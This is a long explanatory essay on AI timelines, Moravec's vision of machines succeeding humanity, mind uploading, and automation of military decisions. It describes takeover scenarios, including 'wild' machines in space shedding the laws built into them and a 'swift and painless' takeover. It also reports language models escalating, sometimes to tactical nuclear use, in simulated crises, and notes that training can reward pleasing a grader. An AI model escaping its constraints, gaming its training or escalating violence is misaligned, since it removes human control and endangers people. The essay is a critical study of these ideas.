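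Benchmark trends are somewhat reliable for forecasting a year or two ahead. They have been right about the direction, and forecasters who were wrong usually expected too little progress. The trends are much less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The error can be large; in Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI, projections from METR's tests were too high by a factor of 33.

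There is less reason to trust forecast dates for general intelligence. Early forecasts failed, today's range covers more than seventy years, and one report led a leading forecaster to shift their median by about three years. The median of a big survey is probably a better guide than any individual's date, but the AI Impacts survey is two years old and its two answers conflict. People who expected slow progress on benchmarks have recently been less accurate than the optimists, so the failure of earlier forecasts isn't a good reason to dismiss near-term dates. It makes sense to plan both for the possibility that AI surpasses humans before 2030 and for a wait of several decades. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be easy to check, unless governments or companies slow development first.

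## What did Moravec mean by "mind children", and should machines succeed us?

Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" because he expected them to inherit human culture, much as biological children inherit genes. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) distinguishes genetic heredity, carried by DNA, from cultural heredity, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. He argued that culture already holds far more information than human genes do and changes much faster, and that it could continue without human bodies once a robot became fully intelligent.

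He had worked most of this out long before *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) called such machines the "progeny of our minds" and expected them to inherit the universe. He continued the argument in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), writing that intelligent machines would learn human skills and share human goals and values.

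### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected mind children to develop from the "universal robot", a machine that could do many physical jobs by running different programs. He expected four generations of these robots, progressing from a lizard's abilities to a person's. He explained the differences between the generations with the example of a robot that keeps banging its elbow while cooking beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen.

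- A first-generation robot follows its program exactly. It goes on banging its elbow until the owner finds it somewhere else to work or the manufacturer changes the program.
- A second-generation robot's program offers several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the left or the right hand, and gives each a number for how desirable it is. Collisions lower the numbers of recent choices and successes raise them, so the robot eventually changes hands.
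- A third-generation robot practises in a simulated kitchen first. Simulated collisions change the numbers just as real ones would, so it can get the real dish right at the first attempt. Its simulation can also include people and what they want.
- A fourth-generation robot adds a reasoning program that tests ideas in the simulation, and its owner can give it a goal as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

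Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gave dates and computer speeds for each generation. By 2000 he had raised all the speeds.

| Generation | Comparable animal | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS in 1993 | MIPS in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | lizard | 2000 to 2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | mouse | 2010 to 2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third | monkey | 2020 to 2030 | 1 million | 5 million |
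| Fourth | human | 2030 to 2040 | 3 million | 100 million |

The robot with human abilities needed 33 times as much computing power in the later version as in the earlier one. The earlier figure was oddly low, since the same article estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10 million MIPS.

Abstract reasoning, which Moravec expected to come last, has come before housework. This matters for his idea of succession because he thought machines would spend decades serving people in their homes, where customers would reject the unpleasant ones, before any could reason as well as a person.

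### Retirement on Earth, growth in space

Moravec expected robots to eventually do all essential work more cheaply than people. Their owners would get rich, but everyone else would lose the wages they needed to buy what the robots made. He proposed taxing robot companies and paying people pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair records that Moravec wanted to start by extending the US Social Security system to workers who had lost their jobs to automation.

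Voters would set the taxes, and robots would have no vote. Engineers would build company law into the machines that ran the companies, so that the machines wanted to obey it. But in the same article, Moravec expected these companies to understand their customers' minds well enough to steer people as adults steer toddlers. If they could, voters would struggle to control the companies for long.

*Robot* described a similar retirement. According to The Futurist (1999), people could enjoy unprecedented wealth and health as early as 2050, but might end up with the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

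Moravec (1978) thought the machines' future lay in space. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, he pointed out that people can live there only inside massive equipment that imitates Earth, while small probes already cope with vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. He later added that high taxes on dangerous work would push companies to do their research on asteroids. If a parent company failed, its machines in space would carry on without supervision. They would redesign themselves, and the laws that engineers had built into them would gradually lose their force. Machines that couldn't keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten.

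Moravec distinguished these "wild" machines from "tame" ones, which people could persuade to look after them for a while. He thought the future belonged to the wild ones and that people should bow out once they could no longer contribute. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, Platt asked him what would happen when the wild machines wanted to use the Earth. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He also expected the machines to recreate people later in simulations, out of interest in their own origins.

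### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec (1989) also proposed moving human minds into computers so that individual people could join in. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

In the 1978 version of this thought experiment, the patient stays awake throughout, and a robot surgeon works in four steps:

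1. It scans a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that imitates them.
2. It runs fine wires from the edges of the clump to the computer, so the program gets the same signals as the neurons.
3. The patient presses a button that switches the brain from the clump to the program and back, and checks that nothing feels different.
4. The surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the clump and moves on to the next one.

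The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. A brain of 86 billion neurons contains 860 million such clumps, so the operation would take 27 years at one clump a second. Moravec meant only to suggest how a transfer might work, and a surgeon could presumably treat many clumps at once. A harder problem is that nobody yet knows which biological details the program would have to copy.

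The transferred person could think a thousand times faster, keep backups in case of accidents and travel by radio. People could also exchange memories and skills. Moravec expected them to do this so often that individuality would wear away, leaving a "community mind".

### Is the copy the same person?

An obvious objection is that the operation kills the patient and leaves a copy that wrongly believes it is the patient. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) called this view "body identity", because it ties a person to a particular body. He defended "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. On this view, the person survives if the process continues, whatever material the process runs on.

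Moravec compared a person to a written message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many copies of a book contain it, and it survives as long as one copy does. He accepted that two running copies of a person would soon have different experiences and become different people. Destroying one copy immediately would leave the person alive in the other, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

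Suppose, though, that a scanner copies a woman without harming her, and the technician then proposes to shoot her because the copy is fine. Most people in her position would refuse. Moravec attributed this reaction to an instinct from the time when everyone had only one copy. That would explain the fear if his theory is right, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

Replacing the brain gradually avoids having two of the same person at once. But Kurzweil pointed out in *Who am I + What am I* that the result is the same as copying someone and destroying the original. He also noted that the body constantly replaces its own material, which nobody regards as death. The patient's button can't show whether the original person survives, because if the program imitates the neurons correctly, the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has.

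The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, even if the result isn't strictly the same person. This defence doesn't require saying that two people are one. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* goes further and predicts that people a century from now will think their grandparents died of superstition because they refused to have their brains preserved and copied. A critic in The New Atlantis compared copying a mind to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. The comparison is less insulting than it sounds, since Moravec himself accepted that pattern identity made the mind something separate from its machinery.

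Even if pattern identity is correct, it gives little reason to see robots as our successors in any personal sense. A robot built from scratch doesn't carry the pattern of anyone's mind. It inherits only culture, and few people would regard their culture's survival as their own.

### Three claims in one

Moravec claimed that machines will replace people, that nobody can prevent this, and that this is good. He rarely separated these claims, but each needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

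Moravec's argument for replacement was economic. He reasoned that communities with more machines and fewer people would expand faster, so the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. This is plausible, but the ratio can fall without anyone dying. If there were one machine for every thousand people and the number of machines doubled yearly, there would be about a thousand machines per person after twenty years, even if the human population stayed the same. Extinction would require something more, such as machines bidding up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. *Robot* compares people in a completely free market to South America's marsupials, most of which died out after competitors arrived from the north. Moravec added that people don't live in a completely free market, because governments tax and regulate. Replacement therefore depends partly on whether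 governments keep that power.

Moravec was less consistent about whether anyone could prevent it. In 2000 he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, but five years earlier he had told Platt that his picture of the future was only "at least 50%" probable. He also thought that writing the laws for robot companies would be the most important thing humanity ever did, which suggests he believed laws could make a difference.

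Moravec thought machines would inevitably succeed us, mainly because each step towards that benefits somebody. People will buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, then one that seems to understand them. But a customer who buys a cleaning robot isn't choosing to have humanity replaced, and nobody else in the process makes that choice either. He also argued that a society that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for any attempt at restraint, but it assumes that whoever builds the machines will benefit from them. If the machines will displace their builders too, every competitor has a reason to stop, provided they all believe this will happen. A few governments could also slow the process considerably, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips.

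The claim that succession is good doesn't follow from either of the others, since an event can be both unavoidable and terrible. Moravec gave several reasons for welcoming succession. One was safety, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the Sun would destroy a humanity that had refused to develop. The danger is real but remote. The Sun is too small to explode and will probably leave Earth habitable for about another billion years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10. These are rough personal judgements, but if they are anywhere near right, rushing to build successors would increase the danger. Safety is also a reason to have capable machines, but they could protect people without replacing them.

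Another reason was that Moravec saw robots as our children. He told Platt that they would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents die of old age, and their children don't take over the planet by force. Moravec also found the prospect more interesting than thousands more years of the "same old human soap opera". That is a matter of taste, and a poor reason to impose the change on people who don't share it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was so appalled that he called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

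### Warwick, de Garis, Kurzweil and Joy

Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor at the University of Reading, agreed that machines would take over but dreaded it. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he described a possible 2050 in which machines rule the Earth and use people as labour. He proposed that people become part machine. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm that opened doors in his department, and in 2002 surgeons attached 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm, which let him move a robot hand in Reading from New York. The experiments showed that nerve signals can control machines at a distance, but they didn't make him better at thinking, which he would need to be to keep up with machines.

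Hugo de Garis, who built "artificial brains" out of reconfigurable electronics, didn't think people would accept succession quietly. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted a war late this century between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk extinction. He counted himself a Cosmist, with misgivings. He expected billions of deaths, based on the growth in the death tolls of major wars, but that figure is guesswork because it comes from a handful of very different wars. Moravec mostly ignored the possibility de Garis raised, that people who expect a technology to kill their families may use force to stop it. If they could win, succession isn't inevitable.

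Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, which would leave no separate group of machines to take over. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he predicted that tiny devices in the brain would link it to outside computers during the 2030s. But merging may only delay replacement. The artificial part of such a mind could keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size, until hardly any of the thinking was biological. In a passage Filiss quotes in *Uploading*, Moravec accepted that a transferred mind that kept replacing its parts to compete with AIs would become something that could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

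Bill Joy's article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, was partly a reply to *Robot*. Joy quoted Moravec's passage about marsupials and asked why anyone would want to pursue such a future. He doubted that a person who moved into a machine would still be the same person, or even human. He also worried that, because robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could copy themselves, a single accident or a small group of attackers could do enormous damage. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research that is too dangerous. His precedent was the US decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty in 1972.

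That precedent supports both sides. Most countries gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. AI is harder to give up because it is useful, whereas few generals wanted biological weapons. However, training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. Joy's proposal looked less practical in 2000 than it does now, because Moravec and others then expected human-level machines to run on cheap computers.

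### Today's defenders of succession

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single authority that can decide for everyone, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it.

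The argument is clearer than Moravec's, but it has gaps. Those able to do something can prevent it by agreeing not to do it, even without a single world authority. The last step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries. It is more convincing when the difference in intelligence is very large, as between people and other apes. On whether succession is good, Sutton said people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Which reaction makes sense surely depends on what the machines do.

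Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, sets a higher standard for humanity's successors. He defines a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1991, as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future. He wants successors to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He doubts that the current AI race will produce them and supports international coordination to slow it.

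In a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller made a more radical argument. He said it may be right for humanity to make way for artificial beings if they could have much better lives than people and both need the same limited resources. But the resources are less limited than this suggests. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so successors could leave it alone and still have almost all of that light, though they might not choose to. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this kind of reassurance to expecting a billionaire to give a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny share of his fortune.

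The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested in 2025 that belief in succession spreads because it comforts people who fear that what they are building may end the human era, by letting them regard that as progress. He may be right about the psychology, but that wouldn't make the belief false.

The table shows where these writers stand on Moravec's three claims.

| | Will machines replace people? | Can people prevent it? | Would it be good? |
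|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | yes | no | yes |
| Warwick | yes, if people stay as they are | by becoming part machine | no |
| De Garis | probably, after a war | possibly, by force | yes, with misgivings |
| Kurzweil | no, people will merge with them | by merging | merger would be |
| Joy | probably, if research continues | yes, by giving up the research | no |
| Sutton | yes, or enhanced people will | no | yes |
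| Faggella | probably | they can at least slow it | only if the successor is worthy |

### Consciousness, values and consent

If the machines that succeed us have no experiences, nothing they achieve will matter to them. Bostrom described such a world in 2014 as a Disneyland without children, full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. Consciousness therefore seems necessary for a good succession, but it isn't enough, because conscious machines could be miserable.

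Moravec avoided the problem. He asked Platt's readers, in effect, how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said it was and behaved as if it was. That test is now useless, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of text written by conscious people and can talk as they do whether or not it has experiences. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. As long as nobody can tell whether machines are conscious, replacing people with them risks replacing billions of conscious beings with machines that experience nothing.

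Shared values are harder to define. Language models are closer to Moravec's idea of cultural heirs than his robots were, since they learn directly from what people have written. But knowing about human values is different from holding them, and later training can reward other things, such as pleasing a grader. Moravec's account also gives little reason to expect values to last. He thought machines in space would rewrite themselves under intense competition, though they might remain decent because a good reputation helps in trade. That would protect machines from one another but not people, who would have little to trade and no way to punish a cheat.

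Faggella might answer that human values are too narrow to bind far greater minds. That may be true, and people have revised their values over the centuries. But somebody has to judge whether a successor is worthy, and people can only do that with the values they have. They can still accept unfamiliar kinds of life without approving of whatever happens to win.

Consent matters even if the heirs would be conscious and kind. If people freely chose, over centuries, to have fewer children or to move into machines, it would be hard to say who had been wronged, but a takeover by equally admirable machines would wrong everyone it killed. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this future, Moravec replied that "they'll get used to it". Most people don't seem to want it. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven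 safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its poll deserves some caution. But the question was only about building such machines, and handing the world over to them would presumably be even less popular.

Moravec once proposed an arrangement that respects choice. In his 1993 article, anyone could become a machine of unlimited power, but they would have to leave Earth and give up their vote and pension. In return, they would get enough money to start a home in space. Everyone else could stay on Earth and remain human. This would satisfy both Cosmists and Terrans, as long as the emigrants never came back. He suggested that law-abiding robot companies could defend the planet against them, but these companies would be subject to Earth's taxes and restrictions, and he expected their opponents in space to develop much faster.

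## Would people still make the decisions in war?

Moravec expected people to hand work over to machines one purchase at a time. Armed forces may hand over decisions faster, because slow decisions can lose battles. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), an article in the US Army journal *Parameters*, the strategist Thomas Adams argued that officers would soon have little choice but to let machines decide.

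### Adams's argument

Adams began with "human space", the analyst Robert Bunker's term for the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. For most of history, soldiers could see or hear the people they attacked. After the invention of radar, crews began firing at marks on a screen, and later some machines took over the firing too. The Phalanx gun, which protects US warships from missiles, can find a target, assess whether it is a threat, track it and destroy it without human help.

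He expected this to spread for several reasons:

1. New weapons act too fast for people to respond.
2. Many are too small and too numerous for people to direct one by one.
3. With so many weapons interacting, the battlefield becomes too complex for a commander to follow.
4. Sensors produce more data than anyone can read, so commanders rely on machines to select what they see.

People are also the most vulnerable part of a weapon and the hardest to make room for, so designers gain a lot by leaving them out. Adams thought people might keep control of a war's aims and its largest decisions, but would rarely decide anything in the fighting. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes his view that robots were leading us to "a place where we may not want to go", and that we probably couldn't avoid it.

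Speed is the strongest of his reasons. A missile flying just above the sea comes into a ship's radar view roughly 28 kilometres away and, at 900 metres a second, arrives about half a minute later. Large numbers are a less serious problem because an armed force can add people, although adding people doesn't make each decision faster. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each target, 17 operators can deal with 100 drones in a minute.

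Neither reason requires a machine with good judgement. Phalanx entered service in 1980 with far less computing power than a modern phone. It has no understanding of war and only has to do a narrow task faster than a sailor. People could therefore lose control of much of the fighting long before anyone builds human-level AI.

The argument from complexity and data is weaker. A year earlier, *The Real Military Revolution* (Adams, 2000) had suggested a different response to the same problem. Adams predicted that networked computers would flood commanders with information, so decisions would move down to squads and individual soldiers. He compared such an army to simulated birds that flock by following three simple rules: keep your distance, match your neighbours' speed and direction, and head for the middle of the group. If well-informed soldiers can organise themselves like this, too much data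 is a reason to decentralise, and machines needn't make the decisions. However, he also expected each squad to run its own robots, which could leave squads with too much data as well.

Later writers mostly repeated the argument from speed. The Nation's *Alexa, Send Nukes* quotes the retired US general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who predicted a "hyperwar" in which people give broad instructions and machines make thousands of individual decisions. According to Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020), American strategists feared that battles which once took days or weeks could take hours or minutes. Big Think's *Hyperwar* was more cautious, describing swarms that fight across a whole battlefield as probably decades away, if they ever came. I think the caution is right. Although shooting down a missile takes seconds, moving an army's fuel and ammunition still takes days, which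 gives the commander planning the move time to think.

### Van Joolen, LeBlanc and the armies of 2020

Van Joolen planned for two kinds of machine on the battlefield of 2020. Supercomputers would stay at headquarters because of their size and cost. They would search huge amounts of data, warn leaders of danger, recommend responses and predict the indirect effects of a decision. Small mobile robots would work in groups, with much weaker computers and little ability to reason. The research he described included aircraft less than 15 centimetres across for laying mines and taking pictures, and a network of ground devices for jamming enemy radio. He calculated that both kinds would still have less processing power than a person, so his plan didn't depend on human-level AI.

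LeBlanc separated command from control, using definitions by the Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann. They defined command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission", and control as the structures and processes that command sets up to manage risk. LeBlanc thought machines already had a permanent place in control. Programs built on experts' rules assessed threats and guided weapons, and other software combined intelligence reports and compared possible plans.

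Pigeau and McCann assumed that AI would never be able to command. LeBlanc thought this was a question of "when", not "if". He argued that human commanders take years to train and suffer from stress and too much data, while machines were starting to learn and imagine. One of his examples was a neural network that could form an image of a blue banana with red spots without having seen one. That is very weak evidence that a machine could one day command, and he admitted that machines were still far from being able to. But he did find a real weakness in defining command as human will. That definition rules out machines however good their decisions are, so it can't help us judge whether people or machines would decide better.

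The table compares these expectations, and two others from the period, with what armed forces had by 2020. The forecast about walking robots comes from a US Army study that E-International Relations describes.

| Expectation | What armed forces had by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers recommend actions to leaders | software that sorted images and reports, while people made the plans |
| Groups of small robots act with little direction | swarms in demonstrations, and mostly remote-controlled robots in war |
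| A third of US deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 | neither goal met |
| Robots walk and run on the battlefield by 2020 | four-legged robots in trials |
| Machines begin to share in command | none |

Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* reports that US forces had no ground robots when they invaded Iraq in 2003, 150 by the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. But soldiers steered most of them remotely, often to deal with bombs. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* described long-range attack drones that could fly without a pilot to coordinates people had programmed in advance.

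The closest thing to Adams's prediction was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries explosives. Libyan government forces used it in March 2020 against fighters loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) calls this the first known case of "killer robots" hunting people. UN investigators reported that the drones could attack without a data link to their operators, but didn't establish that any drone had chosen and killed a person by itself.

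### Why people might still be needed

Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that planners had dismissed the importance of people before. In the 1960s the US Navy and Air Force expected missiles to make dogfighting obsolete, and they largely stopped teaching it. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, each lost one plane for every two it shot down. The Air Force then improved its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy founded its TOPGUN school to train pilots. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 planes for each one it lost, but the Air Force's ratio didn't improve.

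Herr also pointed to chess tournaments in which people working with ordinary programs had beaten supercomputers. He concluded that planning, intelligence analysis and command would almost certainly remain human work in 2030. The Vietnam example shows that training can matter more than technology, but the chess example is out of date, because programs are now so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything. He also said that computers couldn't reliably spot a traffic light from a moving car, but within a few years they could.

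Herr's point about hacking has held up better. One side might use cyber weapons to feed false positions to the other side's robots, and a robot with no person nearby may have no way to notice. Herr called this a paradox because the same countries were counting on both powerful cyber weapons and reliable autonomous machines. He noted that Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch video from American drones, which was possible because the signal wasn't encrypted.

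He also gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported a handful of American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use many more, and ground radar showed nothing, so he called it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Such scepticism is valuable because even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, only about 1% of the alarms are genuine. In a fictional story in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI adviser reports an approaching drone swarm with 98.7% confidence, after a week of correct warnings. An officer would need to know whether that figure already allows for how rare such attacks are. A well-designed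 machine could allow for this, as Petrov did, but its designers would have to know how often its sensors fail in conditions they had never tested.

Other writers argue that command should stay with humans for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation", because it takes creativity and experience. Accountability is a better reason than creativity, which machines may acquire. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that if a machine chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame its programmer or its commander for a war crime, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a war can't be just unless someone can be held responsible.

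A Quillette article replied that responsibility can fall on whoever approves the machine's settings, or on the commander of the unit that uses it. This works for a predictable machine with a narrow job, but less well for a system that learns, because a commander can't foresee everything it might do. The article also claimed that a table matching weapons to targets could handle most questions of proportionality, the legal rule against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Such a table can match a missile to a tank, but it doesn't settle how many civilian deaths destroying the tank would justify.

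People can easily shift the blame when a machine causes harm. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes how a chess-playing robot seized a boy's finger during a match. One official said his organisation had nothing to do with the robot, and a post about the accident said the robot "did not like such a rush".

### When people simply agree with the machine

Keeping a person involved does little good if that person always accepts the machine's advice. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, its users followed the advice about 65% of the time.

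The laboratory subjects were students, not soldiers, but similar things have happened in war. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

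Training can help people judge when to rely on a machine's advice. In a 2024 study, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more relied on it less blindly. But training doesn't give an operator more time, and it can't restore options that the machine has already removed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that by the time people begin their review, software for intelligence work has already narrowed the choices they consider.

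Israel's war in Gaza raised the same problem on a much larger scale. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked every target independently. If the report is accurate, people made thousands of decisions with almost no time to consider them.

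### Drones, targeting and the rules

Armed forces usually describe human control by a person's role in the decision. The American Security Project explains that a person "in the loop" makes the decision using the machine's data, while a person "on the loop" watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. A person overseeing Phalanx in its automatic mode is on the loop.

In Ukraine, jamming has been a bigger reason than speed for moving people out of the loop. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio, and jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Both sides now use drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints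 of those ranges, hitting ten targets takes about 13 drones instead of 67.

With these drones, a person still chooses the target, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that some Ukrainian munitions use force without human approval in their final stage. Jamming doesn't always force armies to automate, because both sides also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't block and which keep the pilot in control.

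At headquarters, AI mostly helps people find and rank targets. The Pentagon's Maven project began in 2017 by identifying objects in drone video. A 2024 CSET report by Emelia Probasco describes how an American army corps used Maven's software in exercises to match the output of the most efficient targeting centre of the Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 at that centre. In March 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for the American strikes on Iran. The admiral in charge said that people always made the final decision to shoot. Maven is much like van Joolen's headquarters computer, though it arrived several years late and runs on language models, which he didn't foresee.

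The main US rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use; exceptions include weapons that defend ships and bases under human supervision. The Modern War Institute article describes a stricter practice in the US Army, which keeps a person in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems.

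Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in 2022 and added detailed instructions in November 2024. The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The appropriate involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, so a ship's crew might supervise an automatic gun while a drone operator approves each strike. Both countries' rules are flexible enough to allow most of what their forces want to do. This flexibility is sensible for missile defence, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when someone has broken the rules.

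AI companies have tried to set limits of their own. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused. He thought that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence but that today's models weren't reliable enough to run them. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

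OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the deadline passed. It accepted lawful use as the general standard but said its models wouldn't independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each shot, this limit may rule out less than it seems to. The dispute was partly about who should decide, and both sides had fair arguments. The Pentagon's was that elected governments, not companies, should set the rules of war, and Anthropic's was that a product's maker knows best when it is likely to fail.

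Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons. Many governments want to ban systems that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block a result. The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, and in November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiators to finish their work. The United States and Russia voted against it. A treaty without the countries that build the most advanced weapons might still discourage others, but it would do little about the competition Adams described.

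### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test an AI commander in a real crisis, so researchers have used simulations. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies chose from 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and to build up weapons. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models helpful and careful.

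That study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been calmer. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts took broadly similar approaches but differed significantly in particular actions. The researchers also told the models to simulate teams made up entirely of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, and this hardly changed the decisions. This suggests that describing the character an AI adviser should have may not be enough on its own to control it.

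In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in completely, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply as a deadline approached, so a short test could easily have missed that it would use nuclear weapons.

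These results are a good reason to keep language models away from nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the simulations don't predict what a model would recommend in a real war. A model may respond as if the exercise were a story, in which a crisis usually gets worse, and its choices are affected by the researcher's list of actions and rules for winning. All the models studied are also older than today's best. The studies do show that small changes in the set-up can change a model's behaviour, which is worrying in a commander however well it performs on average.

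### If the machine's judgement were better

Most of the argument so far has concerned machines that are fast but have poor judgement. AI that surpasses human intelligence would change that argument, because it might understand an enemy's intentions, the laws of war and the likely results of an attack better than any general. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* points out that people have remained the central decision makers through every earlier change in weapons, from the stirrup to the atomic bomb, and that general AI could displace them.

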